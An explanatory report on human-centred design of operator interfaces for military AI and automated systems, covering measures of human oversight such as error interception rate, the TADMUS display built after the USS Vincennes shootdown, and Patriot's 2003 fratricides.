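# Human-centred design of operator interfaces for military AI systems

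## What human-centred design is and how its effect on oversight can be measured

Human-centred design develops a system around the people who will use it. Designers study those people's work, build trial versions with them and test how well they perform with each version. Armed forces apply the method to interfaces, the displays and controls through which operators supervise automated and AI-enabled systems such as air defences, drones and software that proposes targets. An operator may have only seconds or minutes to judge whether the system is right. Better design should improve that judgement, but the usual measures of interface quality were not designed to test whether it does.

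An operator in an air-defence command post might see an object on her screen that software has labelled a hostile drone after combining data from several sensors. She can accept or reject the label, but if the screen shows only the label and two buttons, she has no grounds for choosing between them. For her choice to be a judgement, the interface has to give her evidence she can weigh separately from the label: the object's speed, height and course, its response to an identification request, and the age of the last radar return. It should also show what else the object might be, whether the software has proved reliable in similar conditions, and how long she has to decide. The reject button has to do something useful, such as holding fire or sending the track to a colleague with another sensor.

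A confidence figure is a poor substitute for this. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) considers a display showing an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. The operator still does not know whether 87% is enough to engage, or what the other 13% consists of.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a more general list of what an overseer needs. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervening. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that can still work in the time left. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met. For example, a radar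 return may arrive too late, or she may miss a warning in a crowded corner of the screen. When her commander alone can hold fire and she cannot reach him, she cannot intervene even with a perfect display. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and so creates an illusion of control.

The software in this example is a decision-support system, which organises information or recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. Puscas separates such systems from autonomous weapons. Software that detects and classifies a target, then presents it to an operator who chooses whether to engage, has some autonomous functions, but that does not make it an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without a further human decision. In practice, a decision-support system leads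 to an attack only if the operator approves it, while an autonomous weapon attacks unless she stops it. Some air defences, for example, have modes in which they engage after a set time if nobody vetoes. The distinction can matter less in use, because an operator who approves every recommendation produces the same attacks as a weapon that needs no approval.

### The four activities

The standard definition of human-centred design comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019), which the International Organization for Standardization reviewed and confirmed as current in 2025. It describes human-centred design as an approach that makes interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and by applying human factors, the study of how people interact with systems. A system is usable to the extent that specified users can achieve specified goals, in a specified context,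 with effectiveness (accuracy and completeness), efficiency (little time, effort or cost for the result) and satisfaction.

ISO defines usability relative to specified goals, so a team that sets the goal as "process tracks quickly" can build an interface that is highly usable by ISO's definition but does not help operators catch a wrong label.

The control of reconnaissance drones, a case Puscas describes, can illustrate the four activities that ISO sets out. Her account covers what the studies found and how the design changed. The requirement and the test below are examples of what a team following the standard would add.

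1. *Understand and specify the context of use.* The team describes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings, including the organisation they work in. Studies of drone operators found that they wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about getting the camera to where the mission needed it, and did not want to spend attention on steering the aircraft.
2. *Specify the user requirements.* The finding becomes a statement that someone can test: the operator must be able to bring a chosen point on the ground into the picture and keep it there without steering the aircraft.
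3. *Produce design solutions.* The designers concentrated on interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw, so that the operator positions the camera and software handles the flying.
4. *Evaluate the designs.* Operators fly realistic missions with a prototype while the team records how long they take to find an object and how often they lose it. The team should also check whether they notice when the flight software goes wrong, because the new design has taken them off the flight controls.

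Based on the results, the team returns to an earlier activity. ISO treats this repetition as unavoidable because many needs emerge only when users react to a proposed solution. Suppose the team later changes the operator's task by adding software that draws a labelled box around each vehicle in the picture. Unless someone adds "recognise and reject a wrong label" to the requirements, nobody will design for it and the next evaluation will not test it.

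Designers use several methods in these activities. Gersh, McKneely and Remington (2005), in *Cognitive Engineering*, describe how the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, a defence research centre, set out to use them. In a cognitive task analysis, researchers interview experts and watch them at work to learn what they notice, remember and decide. In the command post, such an analysis might find that experienced operators look first at whether an object is following a civil air route, so the screen should show the route. A prototype is any limited version of the system that people can try, from a paper sketch to working software. In a usability test, users carry out set tasks on a prototype while observers record their errors, times and the points where they get stuck. Gersh and colleagues caution that designers will not get the performance gains they want from asking about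 users' preferences in look and feel unless they also study human performance.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, applied this kind of process to oversight itself, on a civilian task. They gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers drew four requirements from the participants' reflections: a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and decision process, a meaningful contribution to the work, and exchange with colleagues and with the AI. The participants then designed interfaces on paper. These requirements are worth having, but paper designs cannot show that an interface meeting them would help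 people catch more errors.

### Technology-centred design and human systems integration

Human-centred design emerged in the 1980s as an alternative to what Puscas calls a technology-centred approach, in which the interface showed what the system's engineers considered essential. An air-defence screen, for example, might have a separate window for each sensor because the engineers built the software sensor by sensor, and the operator would have to combine the readings in her head. Puscas counts the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner among the failures to which poor display design contributed. However, designers were already experimenting with user participation in the 1970s, and one expert whom Puscas interviewed thought that the integration of users' views had often remained superficial.

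Official documents call for "readily understandable" displays, which designers can take to mean simple ones. Many specialists in cognitive systems engineering object that a simple screen hides a system's complexity from the user without reducing it. Puscas, who favours neither simple nor cluttered displays, argues that operators need to observe a system's state, predict its behaviour and influence what it does. In her view, an interface gives them real control only if it is highly usable and they have the training to use it. Both conditions are harder to meet when systems are more autonomous.

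Armed forces treat interface design as part of a larger practice, human systems integration, partly because operators need training. The US Department of Defense defines this practice as a systems-engineering and management process. It covers the design of equipment to suit its users, how many people a system needs, who they should be, and their training, health, safety, protection from attack and living conditions. Interface designers control a small part of this work. Other people in the same programme decide how many operators share a shift and how much practice they get, which also affects oversight.

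Policy has required this integration for years, but practice has lagged. *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026) gives likely reasons. Where a call for bids does not mention human factors, contractors leave the work out to keep their price down. Formal reviews are too infrequent to guide software that changes every few weeks. Large defence firms also tend to treat human factors as a compliance task with little influence on design. By contrast, developers of the US Army's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System made sessions with soldiers a regular part of their development cycles.

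Ratanaphruks also used public sources to score ten military software programmes. Those with more user involvement and more flexible contracts tended to have better usability and adoption. She claims only an association, and even that is uncertain because the sample is small, most of the programmes come from one service, and newer ones may have scored well because critics have had less time to report their faults. More importantly for measuring oversight, her outcome evidence covers whether people could use the software and wanted to, but not how many machine errors they caught.

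### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

The air-defence operator's role is supervisory control, which means she monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed instead of performing the task herself. To do this well she needs situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, such as a small object flying low and slowly towards the base. Level 2 is understanding what it means, in this case that the course and speed fit a friendly drone on its way home. Level 3 is anticipating what comes next, such as a turn at a known point on the return route. If the object does not turn, she has reason to revise her view. A label such as "hostile drone" gives her a Level 2 interpretation before she has formed her own. This saves time when the label is right, but when it is wrong she may not have looked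 closely enough at the Level 1 information to notice the error.

An operator shows automation bias when she accepts a recommendation despite contrary evidence on the screen, or overlooks an object because the software did not flag it. She needs calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. If she distrusted everything, she would also reject correct warnings. If a classifier is nearly always right over open sea but often wrong beside a civil airport, no single level of trust suits both places.

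Improving the machine does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Puscas describes Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. People cannot stay attentive when almost nothing happens, so they turn to other tasks, and their manual skills fade. With each correct label, they also learn to see checking as wasted effort. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who sees 50 labels a shift will see a wrong one about every 20 shifts. Researchers call the result the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

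An unreliable machine can let through more errors than a reliable one, even if its operator catches a larger share of them. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the operator catches 60% of those, 2% of recommendations get through as errors. If only 1% are wrong and the operator catches none, 1% get through. The second arrangement lets through fewer errors, but nobody is in a position to stop them, and they can cluster in conditions the software handles badly.

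*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also points out that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, then appoint the same experts to check them. Operators have still caught automated errors in some settings, although aids such as training and confidence scores have not helped consistently. The UK Ministry of Defence's concepts centre has suggested interfaces that keep operators mentally engaged by having them search for defined objects or explore anomalies. Endsley told Puscas that the answer is to give operators meaningful tasks. Another of Puscas's interviewees described control centres where nothing happens and then something suddenly does, and thought it hard to make sense of the situation "no matter how good the interface is".

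### Measuring oversight separately

Evaluations of an interface can report four things. User satisfaction is whether operators like it. Speed is how quickly they work with it. Task performance is how often operator and machine together reach the right result. Oversight is whether the operator notices that the machine is wrong, or unsuited to the situation, and corrects or stops it in time. An interface can improve the first three while leaving oversight unchanged or making it worse, for instance by making approval quick and pleasant when the machine is usually right.

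The direct measure of oversight is the error interception rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that its operator rejects or corrects. Overall accuracy, the share of all recommendations that the operator correctly accepts or rejects, cannot replace it. For example, if a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, an operator who accepts them all is right 95% of the time but intercepts no errors.

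| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 50) | Correct ones rejected (of 950) | Decisions right | Error interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Selective | 30 | 19 | 96.1% | 60% |
| Suspicious | 30 | 60 | 92.0% | 60% |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 950 | 5.0% | 100% |

The first reviewer could be asleep with a finger on the button and would still be right 95% of the time. The selective reviewer stops 30 of the 50 errors, and accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points, a difference that a small trial could easily miss. The arithmetic is general. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the error interception rate and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects, then

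accuracy = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *ph*.

When the machine's error rate *p* is 5%, an operator who catches every error can raise overall accuracy by at most five percentage points over one who catches none. Overall accuracy therefore becomes a weaker measure of the operator's supervision as the machine improves.

An operator who rejects everything catches every error, as the last row of the table shows, so an evaluation needs *f* as well as the interception rate. Accuracy also counts the two kinds of mistake as equal, although their consequences differ in air defence. Accepting a false "hostile" label may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, while rejecting a true one may lose the base. Commanders have to decide how to weigh these outcomes, since no formula supplies the weights.

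Small samples also make oversight hard to measure. If an operator catches 30 of 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%. If the operator catches three of five errors in a short trial, it runs from about 23% to 88%. A reliable system makes few errors, so testing oversight of it takes either a very long trial or errors planted by the testers. Planting many errors makes the system look less reliable than it is, which may put operators on their guard.

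Civilian research has only partly adopted such measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, selected because each used some objective measure of whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 reported over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, which is the complement of the interception rate. They conclude that neither ratings of trust and confidence nor the rate at which people agree with a system necessarily shows whether people rely on it when they should.

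Measured rates of over-reliance depend on how it is defined. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person first answers correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches. This isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires an answer before the advice appears, and an air-defence operator may see the AI's label as soon as she sees the track. Another solution is to use a comparison group. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, counted the cases in which assisted reviewers followed an incorrect AI recommendation while unassisted reviewers got the same point right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes.

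Splitting results in this way can change the conclusion about a design. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's two leading candidate answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but by 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The average gain of about ten points across all the questions makes the aid look successful. The results do not establish that it supports oversight, though 76 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

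What the interface shows seems to matter here. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked factual claims, again where the model was unsure. Showing them search results and the evidence the model had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did not lower it where the model was wrong. Other forms of assistance helped more when the model was right, but misled people when it was wrong. That favours giving the air-defence operator the track data before the label, or at least beside it. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, designs that made people think harder about the advice, or offered a second opinion, also improved reliance, while displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect. But 20 of those 22 studies used novices, and none of this work tested trained crews at a radar screen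 with seconds to decide.

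## A naval air-defence display designed after the USS Vincennes shootdown

After the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, the US Navy began studying how officers judge an approaching aircraft. Its researchers designed a display around what they learned. In simulator tests in the 1990s, they compared the decisions that trained crews at radar screens made under time pressure with and without the display.

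### The shootdown

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, with about 290 people on board. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, heading towards the ship. About three minutes later an operator read a military identification code that the crew linked with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The crew repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio but got no reply. Once it was within about 15 miles, the captain heard reports that it was descending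 and gaining speed. He fired two missiles when it was ten miles away. They hit it at 13,500 feet and killed everyone on board.

The airliner had in fact climbed steadily from take-off. It was inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from the centre line, and was transmitting the code air traffic control had assigned it. But the ship reported that it had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of that figure to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the aircraft fell. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted Fogarty's findings with the Pentagon's first public account, in which the aircraft was diving and outside its airway.

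Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. An officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to show he had heard, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 identification.

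### Correct data and wrong reports

Accounts differ on whether the crew misread good data or the display misled them. Fogarty found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had worked as designed and collected accurate data. The operator who called out a falling altitude had a console that showed it rising. Two Navy medical specialists advised the inquiry on how this could happen, and Fogarty drew on their idea of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. He also allowed that the operator may have simply mixed up range and altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the altitude reports without checking them. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report as head of US Central Command, noted that the adviser could have seen the climb by glancing at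 the console in front of him. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, put more weight on information the consoles left out. A console showed an aircraft's current altitude as a number but did not show earlier values. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember the previous number and compare it with the current one, often while switching between several aircraft. People do this badly under stress, so Hutchins and colleagues treat the missing history as a cause of the error.

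Fogarty's inquiry also found faults in the equipment. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude. The identification equipment read coded replies from a set distance, which did not change as the selected aircraft moved. The operator left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the military code may well have come from an aircraft on the ground. If so, the F-14 identification began with a poorly designed control, before any of the altitude reports. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the lack of altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for more "human engineering" of the displays.

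The two explanations are compatible. The Vincennes's radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. People in the room were reading out the correct, rising numbers shortly before the captain heard that the aircraft was diving. A line on a screen would have made the climb much easier to see, but it would not have made the captain look away from the gunboats or made his adviser doubt colleagues he trusted. Even the right altitude might not have saved the flight. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one fact would have settled the matter, while Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

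### How officers decide, and where they go wrong

Crist had suggested a programme to study stress in warship command centres, and Fogarty had recommended research on it. The Navy set up Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the Office of Naval Research sponsored. Its researchers also had in mind the 1987 attack on the USS Stark, whose commander judged an approaching aircraft harmless and did not engage it before it attacked. A new display would have to help officers defend against real threats as well as hold fire on harmless aircraft.

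The programme followed the cycle that the ISO standard later described. It focused on two users, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who work as a pair in a ship's combat information centre. In a cognitive task analysis, researchers examined 14 real incidents and found 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was going on and 80 about what to do. Officers meant only 20 of those 80 as final actions, and made the rest to get more information, manage resources or improve their position.

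Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, give the results that shaped the design. In 87% of the information transactions involved in assessing a situation, officers matched events to patterns they already knew. In 12% they built an explanation for facts that did not fit a familiar pattern. When choosing what to do, they picked a recognised tactic 94% of the time. (Hutchins and colleagues report the same analysis with slightly different figures, 87% and 13% for assessments and 95% for actions.)

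Earlier decision aids had mostly helped users generate and compare options. These officers seldom compared options, because the response usually followed once they had decided what an aircraft was. The TADMUS designers therefore concentrated on helping them assess the situation. This made sense, but a study of how experts decide does not show that they decide well. The Vincennes crew had also matched a pattern, in their case an aircraft from a military airfield that was closing on the ship during a battle and ignoring warnings. A display that only sped up pattern-matching could have led them to the same mistake sooner.

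To find out where officers went wrong, the researchers also put six pairs of experienced officers in a simulator with existing shipboard displays, while other Navy personnel played the rest of the team. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important contacts in each and many more in the background. On average, the pairs carried out only half the actions their rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as failing to defend the ship when an aircraft came within range to fire.

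Memory failures were common. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, a track being the system's record of one detected object. They remembered a descending aircraft as climbing or an approaching one as moving away, and attributed a warning to the wrong track. The track number of the airliner the Vincennes shot down had changed from 4474 to 4131 during its short flight, although Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link. Officers also made errors of judgement. Some kept their first view of a track through the whole scenario despite new data, or judged it by old intelligence and by what similar aircraft had done.

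Hutchins and colleagues counted two wrongful engagements, both of Mirage fighters. In one, the officers had not established the aircraft's identity, and in the other, they had neither warned it nor pointed a fire-control radar at it. The researchers counted these as errors because the officers skipped those steps, not necessarily because the aircraft should have been spared. So although the study looked closely at errors, it did not measure how often officers would shoot down a harmless aircraft.

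### What the designers put on the screen

The designers wanted the prototype to organise data the ship already had, leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, and replace numbers with pictures where it could. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe six modules, four of which were designed to address particular errors.

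| Error in earlier tests | Module | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting whether an aircraft was climbing or approaching | Track history (later called track profile) | A plot of the track's altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and of the ship's own |
| Missing a required action, or forgetting whether someone had taken it | Response manager | A bar for each planned action, running from the earliest to the latest useful moment, with colours for actions done and still to do |
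| Keeping a first impression despite new data | Basis for assessment | Evidence for the current assessment, evidence against it, and the assumptions it required |
| Overlooking one track while dealing with another | Track priority list and alerts | The most important tracks in order, with the next action and latest alert for each |

The other two modules were a track summary and a comparison to normal values. The track summary showed current values with clear labels. The comparison used coloured squares to show whether a track's speed, altitude and other features were typical of a threat or a non-threat.

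Track history addressed the altitude problem on the Vincennes. An officer could see the climb without having to remember earlier readings, and could see whether the aircraft was close enough to fire. Basis for assessment addressed the crew's certainty. For Flight 655, it might have listed the airfield, the closing course and the unanswered warnings as evidence of a threat, and the steady climb, the civil airway and the code from air traffic control as evidence against one. The assumptions it listed might have included that the aircraft carried a weapon. Morrison and colleagues wanted the list to prompt officers to check their assumptions, for instance by sending a friendly aircraft to look, though the Vincennes had none available.

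Hutchins and colleagues explain the design by distinguishing status displays from command displays. A command display gives the user an instruction without the reasons for it, for example "engage track 4131". A status display shows the situation, for example that track 4131 is at 12,000 feet, climbing and inside an airway. The paper cites research that found people understood a system's state more accurately with status displays. A person given only a command has to infer the situation that would justify it, and when the command is to fire, she needs to be able to check it first.

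The designers also kept the raw data available for every track. Officers who had tried earlier versions said they wanted to see it before deciding to engage.

The response manager combined the two kinds of display. Each bar gave a command by naming an action, while a moving pointer showed the track's range and therefore why the action was due. Some prompting was reasonable because omissions had been the most common error, but Hutchins and colleagues wanted to avoid a "checklist mentality" in which officers stopped using their own initiative.

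The prototype still displayed its own assessment of whether a track was a threat and its own ranking of which tracks mattered most. The track summary showed the threat assessment next to the basic data, and an officer who accepted it there had little reason to check the basis for assessment.

### The trial with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams in the Navy's simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 16 runs in each condition. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, where teams had to deal with many aircraft in a short time and the intentions of many were unclear. Before the test, the teams trained on both sets of displays and ran two practice scenarios.

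At set moments the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, possibly because the threats were by then obvious on any display. The early gain is useful because officers still have time to ask questions, send an aircraft to look or coordinate with other ships.

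Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings, and illuminated about as many aircraft with radar, as teams without it. Several experts argued that this was not a failing, because warnings and illumination are provocative and a commander with a good picture of the situation may rightly hold back. This is plausible, but the counts would be the same if officers had forgotten to warn some aircraft, and the earlier simulator study had counted a missing warning as an error.

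Officers would also have taken more defensive action if the display had just made them quicker to defend themselves against all aircraft, harmless or hostile. Morrison and colleagues report no rate of wrongful engagement, with or without the prototype. Similarly, their measure of critical contacts gives the share of important tracks that teams named, but not how many unimportant ones they also named. The trial therefore provides more evidence about preventing an attack like the one on the Stark than about preventing a mistaken shootdown like the one by the Vincennes.

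The teams' conversations give better evidence that the display worked as intended. Officers talked less with it, mainly because they exchanged less basic sensor data. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clarify something. With the prototype, a smaller share of these concerned a track's speed and altitude, electronic emissions or identity, all of which it displayed. It did not display a track's position on the map or its response to a warning, and the share of clarifications about these did not change. Enthusiasm for a new screen would not easily explain this pattern. The prototype may also have helped with confused track numbers. Officers tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and teams more often asked which track an unclear order meant, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

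The officers liked the prototype, rating its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its usability at 4.16 out of 5. Observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it 66% of the time. They mostly used the upper half of the screen, which held the track summary, the track history and the response manager. The basis for assessment was in the lower half. Officers said this component helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. Those ratings are opinions, and the condition about time matters because Captain Rogers, who had under four minutes and a gun battle to run, might never have read the basis for assessment.

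The trial also showed the value of testing designs that look right in theory. Officers did not like the "comparison to normal values" module or use it as the designers had intended, although it supported pattern-matching, the method they used most, and so should have been among the most popular. The designers dropped it from the second version. Its read-out of electronic emissions had probably been useful, because it saved officers from asking a colleague, and the track summary in the second version includes similar data.

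Officers also wanted the new display linked to the map, more tracks in the priority list, more freedom to arrange the screen, and the ability to override the system's priorities and threat assessments. In the version they tested, an officer who thought the system had misjudged a track could ignore its assessment but not correct it. The screen would keep showing an aircraft as a threat even if she had good reason to think it was civilian, and officers might base later decisions on that label. Morrison and colleagues say they built the officers' suggestions into the second version, but their description of it does not mention an override.

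The trial was also small, with only eight teams, and the researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so nobody knows which ones produced the gains. The prototype was always an extra display beside the existing ones, so the effect of its design is hard to separate from the effect of having another screen. It was natural to design and test for human error, because on the Vincennes the people were wrong and the machine's data were right. But the new display added machine judgements of its own, and Morrison and colleagues do not report giving teams wrong threat assessments to see whether they would reject them, or how often teams caught the display's errors.

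### Later tests and a 2026 successor

Schmorrow's 1998 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system*, continued the usability testing. The programme's last experiment combined the display with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) set out the plan. Eight six-person teams would work on the standard simulator, and eight more would also have the display and training in decision-making and teamwork. The training was cut to about five and a half hours, from the twelve and a half that all the programme's courses would have needed. Part of it used the display, which let a team replay a scenario, pause it at a difficult moment and discuss what to do next time.

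This design could show whether the display and training together helped, but it could not cleanly separate their effects. Five teams had used the display without the training in 1998, mainly so that the researchers could refine their procedure. Johnston and colleagues also planned to track the tactical action officer's eyes to see which modules the officer looked at during the critical minutes. They had found it hard to get raters to agree on the team performance index. Morrison and colleagues had used a form of this index to score defensive actions, which is a reason for some caution about the 1996 result. Four teams had completed the new experiment when Johnston and colleagues wrote their paper, which reported no results.

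None of these papers reports a ship going to sea with the display. In 1996 its designers were still working to connect the modules to shipboard data systems. In 1999 it ran alongside the simulator without exchanging data, and role-players smoothed over any differences between the two. The training was closer to use than the display was. The researchers ran it with students at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, and a separate programme had refined the teamwork course to support instructors aboard ships.

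The Office of Naval Research has since funded a new design for the same kind of task. *Design Considerations for Augmented Reality Supported Tactical Decision Making Systems* (Smarr, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proposed showing alerts in augmented reality, which overlays digital information on the user's view of the real world. An officer could then read an alert without looking away from her work, but a badly placed alert could hide something she needed to see.

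The design sorts alerts into five tiers. Alerts in the two most urgent tiers appear at the bottom centre of the view with a sound, and stay until the user acknowledges them. A tier 1 alert is red with its full text, while a tier 2 alert is grey with a blinking border. The other three tiers go into a panel on the right that the user can resize or collapse. Tier 3 is yellow with a quiet sound and a timer showing how long ago the alert arrived, tier 4 has no timer, and tier 5 is silent. An officer could judge an alert's urgency before reading it, and routine updates would stay available without interrupting her.

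Smarr and colleagues describe their approach as human-centred, but they drew the design from published research and report no study of naval officers at work. They also do not explain how the system would assign alerts to tiers, which it could do wrongly. If it put the first sign of an attack in tier 5, the alert would arrive silently in a panel the officer might have closed. When an officer acknowledges a tier 1 alert, that shows only that she dismissed it, not that she checked it or agreed with it. The proposal covers only alerts, so it has no counterpart to the list of evidence and assumptions in the 1996 display. Smarr and colleagues plan to test its usability, its effect on decisions and the mental effort it demands. To learn whether it supports oversight, they would also have to put some alerts in the wrong tier and count how many of them the officers notice.

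## The Patriot missile system and its operators

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software falsely indicated an incoming missile, and its crews did not stop the engagement. The interceptors destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three aircrew. These errors began in the software, whereas on the Vincennes people misreported correct data from the ship's systems. By 2003, the Army had been running a human systems integration programme on Patriot for most of two decades.

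Much of the public account of why that programme did not help comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. He had also warned the Army about Patriot's automation in 1992, so he is well informed but not a neutral judge.

### How Patriot classifies and engages a track

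A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three in the van. A tactical control officer and an assistant supervise the engagement, and a third soldier runs the communications. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

The software classifies each track mainly by how the object flies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features the software analyses. Patriot also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A missing reply counts towards a hostile classification. The operator's radar screen shows a symbol for the kind of object the software has reported, such as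 a ballistic missile.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. The modes therefore differ most when the operator does nothing. An inattentive crew may fail to stop an attack in semi-automatic mode or shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

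Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use this mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, units used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left operators too little time to work through each step. Patriot's apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

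Patriot was poorly suited to conditions in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in a month when Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If only one sortie in 10,000 had produced a false missile track, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of their missile warnings would have been wrong. Even an extremely accurate classifier can therefore produce warnings that need checking.

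### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair, at the speed and height required by the published procedures. As it started to descend, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

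The crew had few ways to check the label. Their equipment for the encrypted form of IFF was working, but the board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have prevented that reply too.

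The crew also had difficulty asking another unit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no access to the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But if it had been a real missile, the crew could have died by waiting. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

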